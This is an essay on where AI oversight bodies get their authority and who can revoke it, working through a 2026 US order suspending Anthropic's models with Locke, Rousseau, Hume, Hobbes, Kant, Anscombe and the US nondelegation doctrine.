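# Where public bodies that oversee frontier AI developers get their authority, and who can take it back

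## The bodies, and the question of their authority

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test those models, collect reports when something goes wrong with them and, in a few cases, order a company to change what it does. These bodies differ widely in their powers and where those powers come from. Some act under a statute, while others work by agreement with the companies they oversee. The most prominent American task force has no statutory basis.

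The strongest use of such power so far came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the directive as barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two newest models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, and it did so that night. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic understood the government to have acted because officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the government's letter gave no specific details.

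Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. One justification for his authority is that export control law gives his department the power to restrict exports. This leaves open what entitled the legislature to give a cabinet secretary that power, and whether it had anything like this use in mind. Another justification, which treats the statute as secondary, is that if a model can help strangers break into computer systems, somebody in government has to be able to stop it. Which justification one accepts affects who can take the power back.

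### Whom the bodies oversee, and how

"Frontier" is a vague word, so lawmakers have defined it with numbers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt) with more than 10^26 computational operations. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the count includes later fine-tuning, and developers with annual revenues above $500 million form a separate class of "large" frontier developers. The threshold is crude because it measures computing rather than what the model can do, but it is easy to apply early because a company can estimate the computing before it knows the model's abilities. The law defines the harm it addresses more precisely. According to National Law Review's summary, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier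 model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

In practice the group is small. Six companies signed the White House's AI accord of September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

Public bodies can oversee frontier AI developers in several ways, and a body may have the power to do one without the others. The mildest is gathering information, for instance by having developers report hacks or models that escape control. Testing goes further, because the body works with the model itself. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers may offer a model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The scheme is voluntary, and its terms are hard to judge from outside because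 the White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A body may also set rules for every developer of a certain kind, tell one company what to do about one model, or impose penalties to enforce its other powers.

The boundaries between these kinds of authority are not firm. The June letter was an order to a single company, yet Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) judged that it was "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could reach other developers too. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a group of vetted partners because the government had asked it to. The public record shows no order to OpenAI, but the company had just watched a rival lose two products overnight, and a request is hard to treat as optional when it comes from someone who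 has recently issued an order. Officials therefore have a fair amount of power beyond their formal powers to command.

### The main bodies

- The US Department of Commerce administers export controls, and with them it can bar a developer from giving foreigners access to a model.
- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the same department, tests models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks under voluntary agreements with developers ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI).
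- The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, negotiates safety pledges with the companies and has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, pointed out.
- California's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports under SB 53, and the state's attorney general can sue developers that break the law.
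- A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act, the state's own frontier AI law, from 1 January 2027, with the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026); the law firm Davis Polk notes that the state's attorney general will share the enforcement.
- The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines.
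- The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, often before release, with the developers' consent.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public.
- The Frontier AI Standards Body is so far only a proposal, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026; it would follow the model of FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a government supervisor.

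The US federal officials who examine the models have no power to stop them. The official task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page covers guidelines, voluntary standards and voluntary agreements, but includes no power to block a release. The centre's budget is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Anthropic says that the US government and the British institute both helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, by arrangement with the company. The order that made the model unavailable came from the head of CAISSI's parent department, who did not need the company's agreement.

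### Power, authority and legitimacy

Power here means the ability to get a developer to do what it would otherwise not do. Authority is narrower. An official has authority when the office is recognised as entitled to decide a matter. The company then has a reason to comply because of who gave the order, even if it thinks the order foolish. A hacker who had knocked Fable 5 offline for three weeks would have had power over Anthropic but no authority.

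Legitimacy, the right to exercise power over others, is a separate question from authority, because a law can give an official an entitlement that no official ought to have. Anthropic's response to the June letter treated the two separately. The company called the letter a "legal directive" and obeyed it, which amounts to accepting the department's authority. But it also said that governments should block unsafe models through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this action fell short. That objection could be right even though Anthropic had an interest in making it, with hundreds of millions of users cut off and a stock market listing in preparation.

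In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six AI governance arrangements, Rost (2026) sets a demanding standard for legitimacy. Officials must justify their decisions with reasons that the people bound by them can access and could reasonably accept. The June letter fails that test if Anthropic described it accurately. But an official who explains a jailbreak in detail may also spread it, and someone who thinks the government had a duty to act will not agree that it lost the right to act by withholding its reasons. So it seems better to use "legitimacy" for the right itself and to treat giving reasons as one possible way to earn it.

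Accountability is different again. Under the definition Rost takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, an agent is accountable if others can see what it does, make it justify itself before a competent forum, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. An oversight body could have a right to its powers yet answer to nobody for how it uses them, or answer fully for powers it should never have had.

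Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightly. Opinion on the June directive was split. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, told his followers that he could not tell whether it was "lawfare" against one company or extreme hawkishness on national security. In February, President Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contract terms, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to the company, saying that a company that describes its product as a munition will find that "eventually a government takes you at your word". Some European lawmakers, whose voters had no say in the matter, spoke of an American "kill switch".

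None of these reactions settles whether Lutnick had the right to act, because people's acceptance or rejection of a power doesn't determine whether it is rightful. Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice because several of the bodies have little else to rely on. CAISSI sees a model only as long as developers agree to show it. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Trump called the accord the Force looks after "morally binding". Under it, the six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If the companies stopped believing in the arrangement, or stopped fearing what might replace it, the Force would have no statute of its own to rely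 on. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, foresee a similar weakness in the body that Hassabis proposed. They expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as an arbiter of standards, and the public to distrust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. All three are experienced specialists, but they cite no survey to support this forecast.

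### Two accounts of where the right comes from

The delegation account holds that the public lends authority to those who govern, on certain terms, and can take it back. On this account, whether Lutnick had the right to sign the letter depends on a chain of delegation. The people adopt a constitution, which sets up a legislature. The legislature passes an export control law, which gives certain decisions to a department and its head. If a link is missing, or if Lutnick went beyond the powers the law gave him, he was able to send the letter but had no right to command. The account allows for taking authority back in two ways. The public can withdraw it without anyone being at fault, or the holder can forfeit it by breaking the terms on which it was lent.

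On the basic-power account, some tasks fall to any public authority whether or not anyone has assigned them, and the plainest example is protecting people from grave harm. A government that can see a catastrophe coming and has the means to prevent it has a duty to do so, and that duty brings with it the right to use the necessary power. On this view, the June letter should be judged by whether the risk was grave and whether a ban on foreign access was a sensible response. Statutes still matter because they settle which officials act and by what procedure, but they organise a power that already existed. The public may therefore choose who does the work and insist that it be done well, but nobody can take back the power itself, because nobody granted it.

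### Three things that can be withdrawn

People who talk of taking power back from a regulator can mean different things. They may want the state to stop controlling the activity altogether. They may accept that control but want a particular body to lose its mandate, meaning its tasks and powers. Or they may only want to remove the person in charge.

British food inspection shows that an official's post, a public body's mandate and the law being enforced can each change separately. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a local council's food officer can inspect meat on sale and seize it if it looks unfit to eat. If the council dismisses that officer, a colleague can use the same powers the next day. In 2000 a new Food Standards Agency took over food safety policy from the Ministry of Agriculture, which had lost much public trust over mad cow disease, and in 2010 ministers moved nutrition policy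 in England from the agency to the Department of Health. Neither change allowed butchers to sell rotten meat. For that, Parliament would have to repeal the relevant law without replacing it. Even then, the officers might keep their jobs for a while, with nothing to enforce.

The same separation holds for AI. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre that is now CAISSI and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre still kept its mandate to test models. Congress could also close the centre, and the government could still have someone else test models.

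A public body can also end an order without losing the power to issue another. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on Fable and Mythos. In his letter, as Sobhan reported, Lutnick tied the decision to the company's promises to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its promises. Lutnick stayed in his post, the department's mandate was unchanged, and the state kept its power over the export of models.

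Both accounts are compatible with dismissing an official or closing a body, but they differ on removing the state's power itself. Suppose a legislature repealed every law that lets the government restrain a frontier developer, and the voters approved. On the delegation account, the public would have taken back, perhaps unwisely, the power it had lent, whereas on the basic-power account it would have left a duty that nobody was equipped to carry out.

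## Authority lent by the public

The delegation account took its classic form in Europe between the 1680s and the French Revolution, when the power in dispute was usually a king's. Most of its vocabulary still comes from three writers of that period. They agreed that rulers hold power on behalf of other people but disagreed about how easily those people can take it back.

The English philosopher John Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), starts with people who have no government. Each may defend himself and may also punish anyone who attacks somebody else. This works badly because everyone judges his own quarrels. So they form one society, give it their private powers of enforcement, and let the majority choose a legislature. Locke argues that the legislature receives only the members' combined power, because nobody can give away more than he has. Since no individual has a right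 to enslave his neighbour, citizens cannot have given their legislature that right.

The members lend their power so that life, liberty and property will be protected, and Locke derives four limits on lawmakers from that purpose. They must rule by published, settled laws that don't change from case to case. The laws must aim at the good of the people. Lawmakers may not raise taxes without the consent of the people, given directly or through representatives. They may not transfer the power to make laws to anyone else.

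The purpose of the authority also limits everyone it is delegated to. In Locke's example, a sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, where he will almost certainly die, but cannot order him to hand over a penny. The sergeant's power exists to preserve the army and the country, and taking the soldier's money does not serve that purpose. By the same reasoning, an official who may switch off a company's best-selling product to protect public safety does not thereby gain the much smaller power to demand a few of its shares.

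In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762), citizens make the laws themselves, in assembly, and lend the government only the authority to carry them out. Rousseau calls government a "commission", which the citizens can limit, change or take back whenever they like.

In *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789), the French clergyman Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès set out precisely what the public lends. France's Estates-General was about to meet for the first time since 1614, and there was no agreement on whether clergy, nobles and commoners should vote separately. Sieyès argued that none of these bodies could settle the matter, because it concerned their own constitution. He said a nation never gives up its right to will. It lends its delegates the exercise of that right, and only as much of it as good order requires, so they cannot change the limits of what they hold. Only the nation can do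 that, through its constituent power, which is the power to make its constitution. The bodies set up under the constitution have constituted power. A parliament that voted itself ten extra years, or a model-testing office that decided on its own to license models as well, would be using power nobody had lent it.

### Agents and trustees

Suppose a public has lent a power and wants it back. Does it need a reason?

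In the chapter *How to Check the Usurpations of Government*, Rousseau describes those who hold executive power as the people's officers, whom the people may appoint and dismiss as they please. Dismissed officers cannot complain of a broken contract, because there never was one; they were doing their duty as citizens. He considers even a hereditary monarchy provisional. Rousseau does think it dangerous to change a government, and advises leaving it alone unless it has become incompatible with the public good. But this is advice about prudence, and a people that ignored it would still be within its rights, though it might be foolish.

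Rousseau wanted citizens to meet at regular intervals, without waiting for a summons, and to open each meeting with two votes that nobody could strike from the agenda. The first was on whether to keep the present form of government, and the second was on whether to leave it in the hands of the people now running it. For a state centre that tests AI models, citizens would vote on whether the centre should exist and then on whether its director should stay. Modern electorates hardly ever get to vote on either question for a body of that size. They choose a legislator or a president, and that one choice covers the testing centre along with everything else the government does.

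Rousseau's officers are agents, like a lawyer whose client can drop her without explanation, while Locke's lawmakers are closer to trustees. Locke calls their power "fiduciary", meaning that they hold it for someone else's benefit, and leaves the people a supreme power to remove or alter the legislature when it acts against its trust. Lawmakers who set out to seize their subjects' property, or to make themselves masters of their lives, forfeit their authority to the people, who may set up a new legislature. Without such a breach, Locke says in the book's closing paragraph, a society that has placed lawmaking in an assembly and its successors cannot take it back while that government lasts, unless it set a time limit. A sunset clause is useful on Locke's view because it returns the power on a known date without anyone having to prove wrongdoing.

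Locke says the people judge whether a breach has happened, since whoever appoints a deputy must be able to discard him when he fails. He expected the objection that this invites rebellion over every grievance, and replied that people put up with many mistakes and bad laws before they rebel. If the rulers refuse the people's verdict, only an "appeal to heaven" remains, by which he meant a fight. The comparison with a private trust fails here because Locke's people are both the injured party and the judge, while a trustee who misuses a family's money answers to a court independent of both sides.

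"Trustee" has a second meaning in politics that is easily confused with Locke's. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgement and would not take their instructions. He was making a claim about discretion, while Locke's claim is about tenure. *Delegation at the Founding* (Mortenson and Bagley 2021) recounts how Thomas Rutherforth, an eighteenth-century English jurist, distinguished how much power an official has from the terms on which he holds it. The US Commerce Secretary, for example, can shut foreigners out of an AI model, but the President can dismiss him at any time. A judge in a minor court may have very little power and keep it for life. A demand for an "independent" AI regulator could therefore be a demand for wide discretion or for secure tenure, and each needs its own argument.

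Many writers have blurred the distinction between trustees and agents. Mortenson and Bagley quote an American editor of Blackstone's *Commentaries*, the standard work on English law, who in 1893 described all delegated powers as "trust powers" that "may be revoked". He compared government to an attorney managing someone's estate. But such an attorney is an agent, and the owner can replace him without alleging fraud.

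No modern state seems to fit either model throughout. Voters in most countries cannot dismiss a legislator between elections, so a legislator looks like a trustee with a time limit. A legislature can repeal the law that empowers a department without alleging fault, which makes the department an agent. The public may therefore be able to take a power back without showing fault at some links in the chain but not at others.

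### One order, traced from the voters down

In an imaginary country with a written constitution, the legislature passes a Model Testing Act, which lets the technology department require test results from any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The Act covers only tests of whether the model can help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The department issues a regulation with a 30-day deadline and appoints inspectors. One inspector writes to a developer to ask for its results.

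The developer asks what gives her the right. She points to her appointment and to the regulation. The department points to the Act, the legislature to the constitution and the last election, and there the answers stop, because the next party up is the public. At each step the claim has two halves. Whoever stood above had the power, and passed down this much of it. An order needs both halves at every link, and what falls when one is missing depends on how high up the gap is:

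- The inspector asks for the company's customer list too. She had authority to ask for test results, so that part of the letter stands and the rest is void. If her appointment had lapsed the month before, the whole letter would fail, and the department could send a colleague the next day with a valid one.
- The department stretches its regulation to cover models trained with 10^24 operations. Every order to a developer in the added range is void, including the politely worded and sensible ones. Orders to the largest developers are still good. The department cannot cure this by trying again, since only the legislature can lower the threshold.
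- The constitution leaves the regulation of business to the provinces. Now the legislature never had the power, and the Act, the regulation, the appointments and all the letters go down together. A province could pass its own Act, or the people could amend the constitution.
- The legislators cancelled the last election and stayed on. On Sieyès's reasoning, they have changed the terms of their own loan, which no delegate can do, and nothing they have passed since then binds anyone. Real courts are reluctant to go this far, partly because it would void the traffic laws along with the Model Testing Act.

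A foolish order can pass all these checks. The developer may be right that the tests are badly designed and the deadline is absurd, and still have to comply. But the order's purpose matters, because it is one of the terms on which the authority was lent. If the inspector wants the results so that her brother can trade in the company's shares, she has no more authority to demand them than the sergeant has to demand a penny, even though her paperwork is in order.

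It also doesn't matter that her letter names a single company, because officials routinely have to apply general laws to particular people. Locke's objection to rule by "extemporary arbitrary decrees" applies when there is no settled law behind the decree. That can happen even where a statute exists, if it has so little content that the official is really making the law as she applies it.

### May lawmakers pass the power on?

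If the Model Testing Act had a single clause letting the department make whatever rules about AI it thinks best, Locke's fourth limit would seem to forbid it. He wrote that the people gave the legislature a power "to make laws, and not to make legislators", so the legislature cannot hand its lawmaking power to others. The developer would be bound by rules written by people whom the voters had not chosen to write them.

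American courts enforce a similar rule, the nondelegation doctrine. The US Constitution vests all federal legislative power in Congress, and Congress may not give it to another branch. Congress may still leave an agency discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, a test that dates from 1928 and is easy to meet. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2000, in a line Mortenson and Bagley quote, that the doctrine had enjoyed "one good year, and 211 bad ones". According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court has struck down a statute on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

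Opponents and supporters of letting Congress delegate its powers to agencies both expected more from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Under a 1996 law, telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate or cap, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects whatever is "sufficient" and each quarter sets the percentage of revenue that companies owe. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that Congress had given its power to tax to the FCC.

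Six justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for them, asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority, and found that it had. She read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum, since an agency that raised twice what it needed would have raised too much. The law also spells out whom to help and with what kinds of service. She refused to require a numeric limit on the levy, because Congress could meet that requirement with a cap of $5 trillion, which would restrain nobody.

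Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the agency had almost unlimited power to set the levy. It had risen from under 4 per cent of the relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37 per cent in 2025, although Congress had not changed the statute. He conceded that part of the rise came from shrinking long-distance revenue. His worry is fair, because a legal limit that permits a ninefold increase may do little to protect the people who pay the levy.

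The disagreement was fairly narrow. All nine justices accepted the intelligible-principle test for the purposes of the case, and both sides agreed that Congress must give more guidance when it hands over more power. The Cato Institute's *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* therefore concludes that the doctrine survived the decision and that no precedent prevents the Court from using it in a future case. The imaginary Model Testing Act would easily satisfy the intelligible-principle test because it names the companies, the kind of testing and the danger, but the one-clause version would probably fail.

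Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a separate opinion that the doctrine has played an even more limited role in national security and foreign affairs, where the President has some constitutional authority of his own. An export ban is therefore harder to attack on this ground than a domestic licensing rule would be. Kavanaugh's examples of early delegation include a 1794 law that let the President embargo shipping whenever he thought public safety required it, a power somewhat like ordering that foreigners be denied access to an AI model.

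He also quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's view that an executive carrying out a statute acts as "the agent of the People", not as the delegate of Congress. If so, authority passes from the people by two routes. They choose a Congress, which gives the instructions, and separately a President, whose officials carry them out. Both oversee the officials and can stop them, Congress by changing the law and the President by changing the personnel. The "chain of dependence" that James Madison invoked in the First Congress ran through the President.

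#### What the founders thought

Historians of the founding fiercely dispute whether the nondelegation doctrine belongs in the Constitution. Mortenson and Bagley argue that it doesn't. They say Locke's rule is about transfer, which in the seventeenth century meant giving something away for good. Locke was answering absolutists such as Jean Bodin, who held that a people could hand all its power to a king and keep none. Francis Bacon had even maintained that Parliament could lawfully enact that there should be no more Parliaments. A legislature that lets an official make rules but keeps the right to overrule him has not transferred its power in this sense. The early Congresses constantly gave officials this kind of authority, over patents, quarantines, embargoes and trade with Native Americans. In more than ten thousand pages of debate from the first decade, Mortenson and Bagley found almost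 no hint of a nondelegation objection, and the few they did find concerned matters such as the routes of post roads.

Ilan Wurman, in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021), draws the opposite conclusion from the silence. Members of Congress did sometimes object to delegation, and the colleagues who outvoted them may have thought only that the particular law was within bounds. He could find only one speaker who seemed to say that there were no bounds. He also sets aside the British precedents that Mortenson and Bagley rely on. Parliament could give Henry VIII lawmaking power without breaching the British constitution because it could change that constitution whenever it liked, whereas Congress cannot change the American one. Philip Hamburger, in *Delegating or Divesting?* (2020), likewise thinks that the founding offers "cold comfort" to defenders of delegation. In *Delegation at the Founding: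 A Response to the Critics*, Mortenson and Bagley repeat that eighteenth-century lawyers could call the same rule legislative in relation to the official who made it and executive in relation to the body that had authorised him.

Mortenson and Bagley seem to have the better reading of Locke. Locke's theory depends on the difference between lending power and giving it away, and it would be odd if he had forgotten that difference in the one passage about legislatures. But Wurman has an argument that does not depend on what anyone said in 1791. The framers gave lawmaking to a large body, drawn from every region and split into two chambers, because they thought such a body would do it well. Voters who lend power to such a legislature have not obviously agreed to let a single department head use it.

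The defence of delegation depends on Congress being able to take the power back. Congress can delegate a power by simple majority, but if the President opposes taking it back, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Legislatures sometimes want this difficulty, since they also delegate to limit what they can do later, but it makes the delegated power less like a loan.

### Did anybody consent?

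David Hume rejected the idea that the public lends governments their authority. In his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748), he pointed out that nearly every government on record began in conquest or usurpation, and that its subjects obey because they were born under it and have never thought of doing otherwise. They would think anyone who asked when they had consented was mad. Locke had argued that people consent tacitly by living in a country, or even by travelling on its roads. Hume replied that a peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages does not freely choose to stay. He compared saying otherwise to telling a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep that he accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

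Hume's second argument may be more damaging than his first. Even if people had promised to obey government, they would need a reason to keep that promise, and the reason is that society could not survive if nobody kept promises. But society could not survive without obedience to government either, so the same reason supports obedience directly and the promise adds nothing.

The American philosopher A. John Simmons accepts much of Hume's first argument but still thinks a state needs a person's consent to have a right to rule them. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he sets out when silence can count as consent. If the chairman of a board moves the meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the members have agreed, because they knew he was asking, had time to object and could easily have done so. Staying in one's country meets hardly any of these conditions.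 Nobody asks, there is no set time to answer, and refusing means emigrating. Simmons therefore reaches a conclusion Hume would have disliked, that existing states lack the right to rule most of their citizens, although it may often be wrong to break their laws for other reasons. In later work he compares the state to a business, whose good service may justify its existence without entitling it to sign people up as customers.

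Defenders of delegation can reply that voters renew the loan of authority every few years at elections. But a voter is choosing between candidates, and the winner's laws will bind her whether she votes or not, so her vote cannot easily be what binds her. Another reply, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, replaces actual consent with the terms that reasonable people would accept. This reply does not require anyone to have actually consented, but it also leaves the public with no consent to withdraw. What remains is an argument that the power is reasonable, which someone could accept while denying that the public had lent anything.

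A more modest reply holds only that those who now have authority must give it up when the public, by some fair procedure, tells them to. It doesn't require that anyone's ancestors lent the state that authority. Hume's facts about conquest therefore don't undermine it, and a country founded in bloodshed can satisfy it if it now has free elections. Simmons could still object that a majority's power to dismiss the government does not bind someone who voted against the majority and never agreed to majority rule. That objection seems right. The modest version explains why officials owe the public an account and why the public may replace them, but it explains much less well why any one person has to obey in the meantime.

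Unlike the peasant, a frontier developer is a corporation, which exists because its founders applied for legal status and its investors wanted the advantages of it. Its executives have lawyers to read the terms and can choose where to build, so if anyone gives informed consent to a body of law, they do. Agreements to let a government centre test a model are even more voluntary, but a company's permission cannot substitute for a grant of authority from the public. Consent is weakest for people who are affected by a government's orders but have no vote. The June order against Anthropic reached foreign employees, who live under American law, and customers abroad, who had never consented to American government and had no means of dismissing it.

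### Can a people act without institutions?

Someone has to act to take back a power. If the public can act only through elections, legislatures and courts, the right to take power back from institutions seems to belong to those same institutions.

Sieyès argued that a nation exists before any constitution and is subject to none. He thought it could not even bind itself by contract, because it would be both parties and could release itself at any time. In his view, any expression of the nation's will is law, whatever form it takes. But it can be hard to tell when a nation has expressed its will. A crowd in the capital, the million signers of a petition and the winners of a snap plebiscite may all claim to speak for the nation on the same day, and choosing between them requires rules about who counts and how. Sieyès located the nation in France's 40,000 parishes and wanted it to elect "extraordinary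 representatives" solely to settle the constitution. The study *Abbé Sieyès* finds a paradox at the heart of his theory, because he was one of the first theorists of modern representation but also wrote as if the nation could do without representatives.

Rousseau argued that without formalities nobody can tell the will of a whole people from the noise of a faction, but that rulers can exploit those formalities by forbidding assemblies in the name of public order and then taking silence for support. The decemvirs, ten magistrates whom the Romans had appointed for a year and then kept on for a second, tried to stay in power by forbidding the popular assemblies to meet. Rousseau's remedy was to set the dates of assemblies in advance, so that a ruler who stopped them would openly be breaking the law.

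That is still the best reply available. A people needs institutions to act, but it need not use the one it wants to restrain. It can vote out a legislature that will not curb a department, or call a convention when the legislature is the problem. The objection succeeds only where one group controls every route at once. In that case, the theory has little to offer beyond Locke's appeal to heaven.

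The public can take back the authority it lends to an AI oversight body, but only slowly and with little precision. Nobody will call a constitutional convention over a small testing centre. Only a few officials and committee members can close or strengthen it, and voters influence them through elections fought mostly over other issues.

### Powers that no individual holds

If the state's authority comes from individuals, they must have had it first. Locke insists on this when he limits the legislature to the powers that individuals could give it. Yet no private person may demand a company's test results, fine it for sending them late, or tax the neighbours to pay for an inspector. Either the state has no right to do these things, or it did not get that right from individuals.

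One answer treats the state's powers as more exact versions of rough ones that everyone has. If a man is storing gunpowder in his cellar, his next-door neighbour may surely insist on inspecting it and stop him from smoking there. But the neighbours have not agreed on how much gunpowder is too much. Locke thought this was why people needed settled laws and known judges, since the law of nature is unwritten and people misapply it when their own interests are at stake. A threshold of 10^26 operations would then be a public decision about where to set a limit that somebody had to set. This answer works well for inspections and orders to stop something dangerous, but less well for late fees and taxes, which protect nobody directly.

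Another answer is that groups can create powers. A chess club may fine a member for missing a match, although no member could have fined him on his own, because everyone accepted the rules on joining. A state could gain powers this way only with the consent that Hume and Simmons could not find. Sieyès held instead that power exists only in the aggregate, so individuals are its origin but have no real power separately. On his view, a nation has its rights simply because it exists. This removes the puzzle, but it also abandons the idea that the public can lend only what its members already had.

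The argument therefore depends mostly on the gunpowder reply, which rests on a power that nobody lent. Early in the *Second Treatise*, Locke asks how a king can punish a foreigner who commits a crime in his country. Locke says the legislature's laws have no authority over the foreigner, who had no part in choosing it. The king may still punish him, because every human being has a natural right to restrain those who endanger others. In Locke's own theory, then, what the public lends begins as a power to protect people from harm, which its first holders did not get from anyone.

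## Authority that needs no grant

Locke holds that individuals may restrain anyone who endangers other people, without needing permission. On the basic-power account, governments have a similar power and need not have received it from individuals. Defenders of the account disagree about why governments have this power, and some versions would let an AI inspector do far more than others would.

### A ruler with no contract to break

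The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a civil war between Parliament and the king. In the chapter *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, he imagines a crowd of people who agree with one another to choose a sovereign, a ruler that can be one person or an assembly, and to treat whatever it does as their own act. The sovereign makes no promise to the subjects, so it cannot break one, and nobody can claim that it has forfeited its power.

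Hobbes thought a contract with the sovereign was impossible because the crowd is not yet a single party that could sign one. He thought it would also be useless, because if some subjects said the sovereign had broken the terms and others disagreed, no judge could settle the matter and they would be back to fighting. Locke later accepted that danger when he made the people the judge, but Hobbes thought people set up governments to escape it. He also denied that his argument favoured kings over assemblies. He wrote that nobody is dull enough to think the people of Rome made a contract with the Romans, and that the Romans could depose them for breaking it.

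Hobbes is only partly a basic-power theorist, because this argument still starts from consent, but he becomes one when he works out what the sovereign may do. The sovereign's task is to keep the peace and defend everyone, and "whosoever has right to the end has right to the means". From this he derives the sovereign's powers to make laws, judge disputes, raise armies and taxes, appoint officials and have books examined before publication, as well as its right to decide which means it needs.

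Hobbes concludes that a sovereign cannot give away its essential powers one at a time. It can let someone else mint the coins and still protect its subjects. But it cannot enforce its courts' rulings without an army, and it cannot maintain an army without money. Any grant of an essential power is therefore void, whatever its wording, unless the sovereign gives up sovereignty altogether. On this reasoning, if a government sold a developer permanent immunity from safety orders, the immunity would be void.

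Subjects cannot end their duty to obey by changing their minds, but Hobbes says in a later chapter that they owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

### Why good intentions are not enough

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that people who cannot avoid living side by side have a duty to live under common public law, even if they never agreed to and don't want to. In *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993), Waldron quotes the main passages and builds his own theory on them.

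Kant's argument begins with property. Anyone who claims a field is telling everyone else to keep off it, and others may think it is theirs. Without a common judge, each person may act on what seems right to him, so nobody is safe from violence, even if everyone is "good natured and righteous". One person also cannot bind the others just by announcing his opinion. Each person must therefore accept a system of public law, and may force the neighbours he is in dispute with to accept it too.

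Kant's argument would apply even if two competent, well-meaning companies disagreed about whether it is safe to release a model that can design viruses. A company's sincere opinion cannot settle what dangers strangers have to live with, so the decision needs public rules and a judge who is not one of the parties. This gives an oversight body a claim to authority even over a developer with an excellent record. It also restricts the body, because an official who acts on a hunch without a basis in law is imposing a private opinion too.

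### From a necessary task to a right

In "On the Source of the Authority of the State" (1978), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe asked what distinguishes a government from a well-organised gang. Both demand money and threaten people who refuse to pay. Members can leave a club that fines them, but hardly anyone can escape government altogether. Anscombe looked for the difference between governments and gangs in the work that governments do.

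Anscombe, following Aristotle, called something necessary if people would miss some good or suffer some evil without it. Nieswandt (2016), in *Anscombe on the Sources of Normativity*, reconstructs her argument for authority with one of Anscombe's own examples. Bringing up children is necessary, and adults cannot do it unless the children obey. Those who have this task and carry it out therefore have a right to obedience that no child gave them. Similarly, people need protection from violence, which requires an institution that tries and punishes offenders, so those who run the institution have a right to whatever belongs to the job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she had already argued in an essay on war that people need society, society needs a state, and the state must therefore have some right to use force.

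Anscombe rejected Locke's claim that individuals may punish wrongdoers before any government exists. In passages quoted in the Mises Institute's *Did Anscombe Justify the State?*, she allows a person to fight off an attacker but not to hunt him down afterwards, because he would be substituting his own opinion for a trial. Anyone who thought him mistaken could attack him on the same principle, and the result would be general warfare. In her view, the right to punish therefore arises only when there are courts.

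If Anscombe is correct, the delegation account's problem with late fees disappears. The state can charge these fees as part of a task that people can't do without, and it doesn't need individuals to delegate that power.

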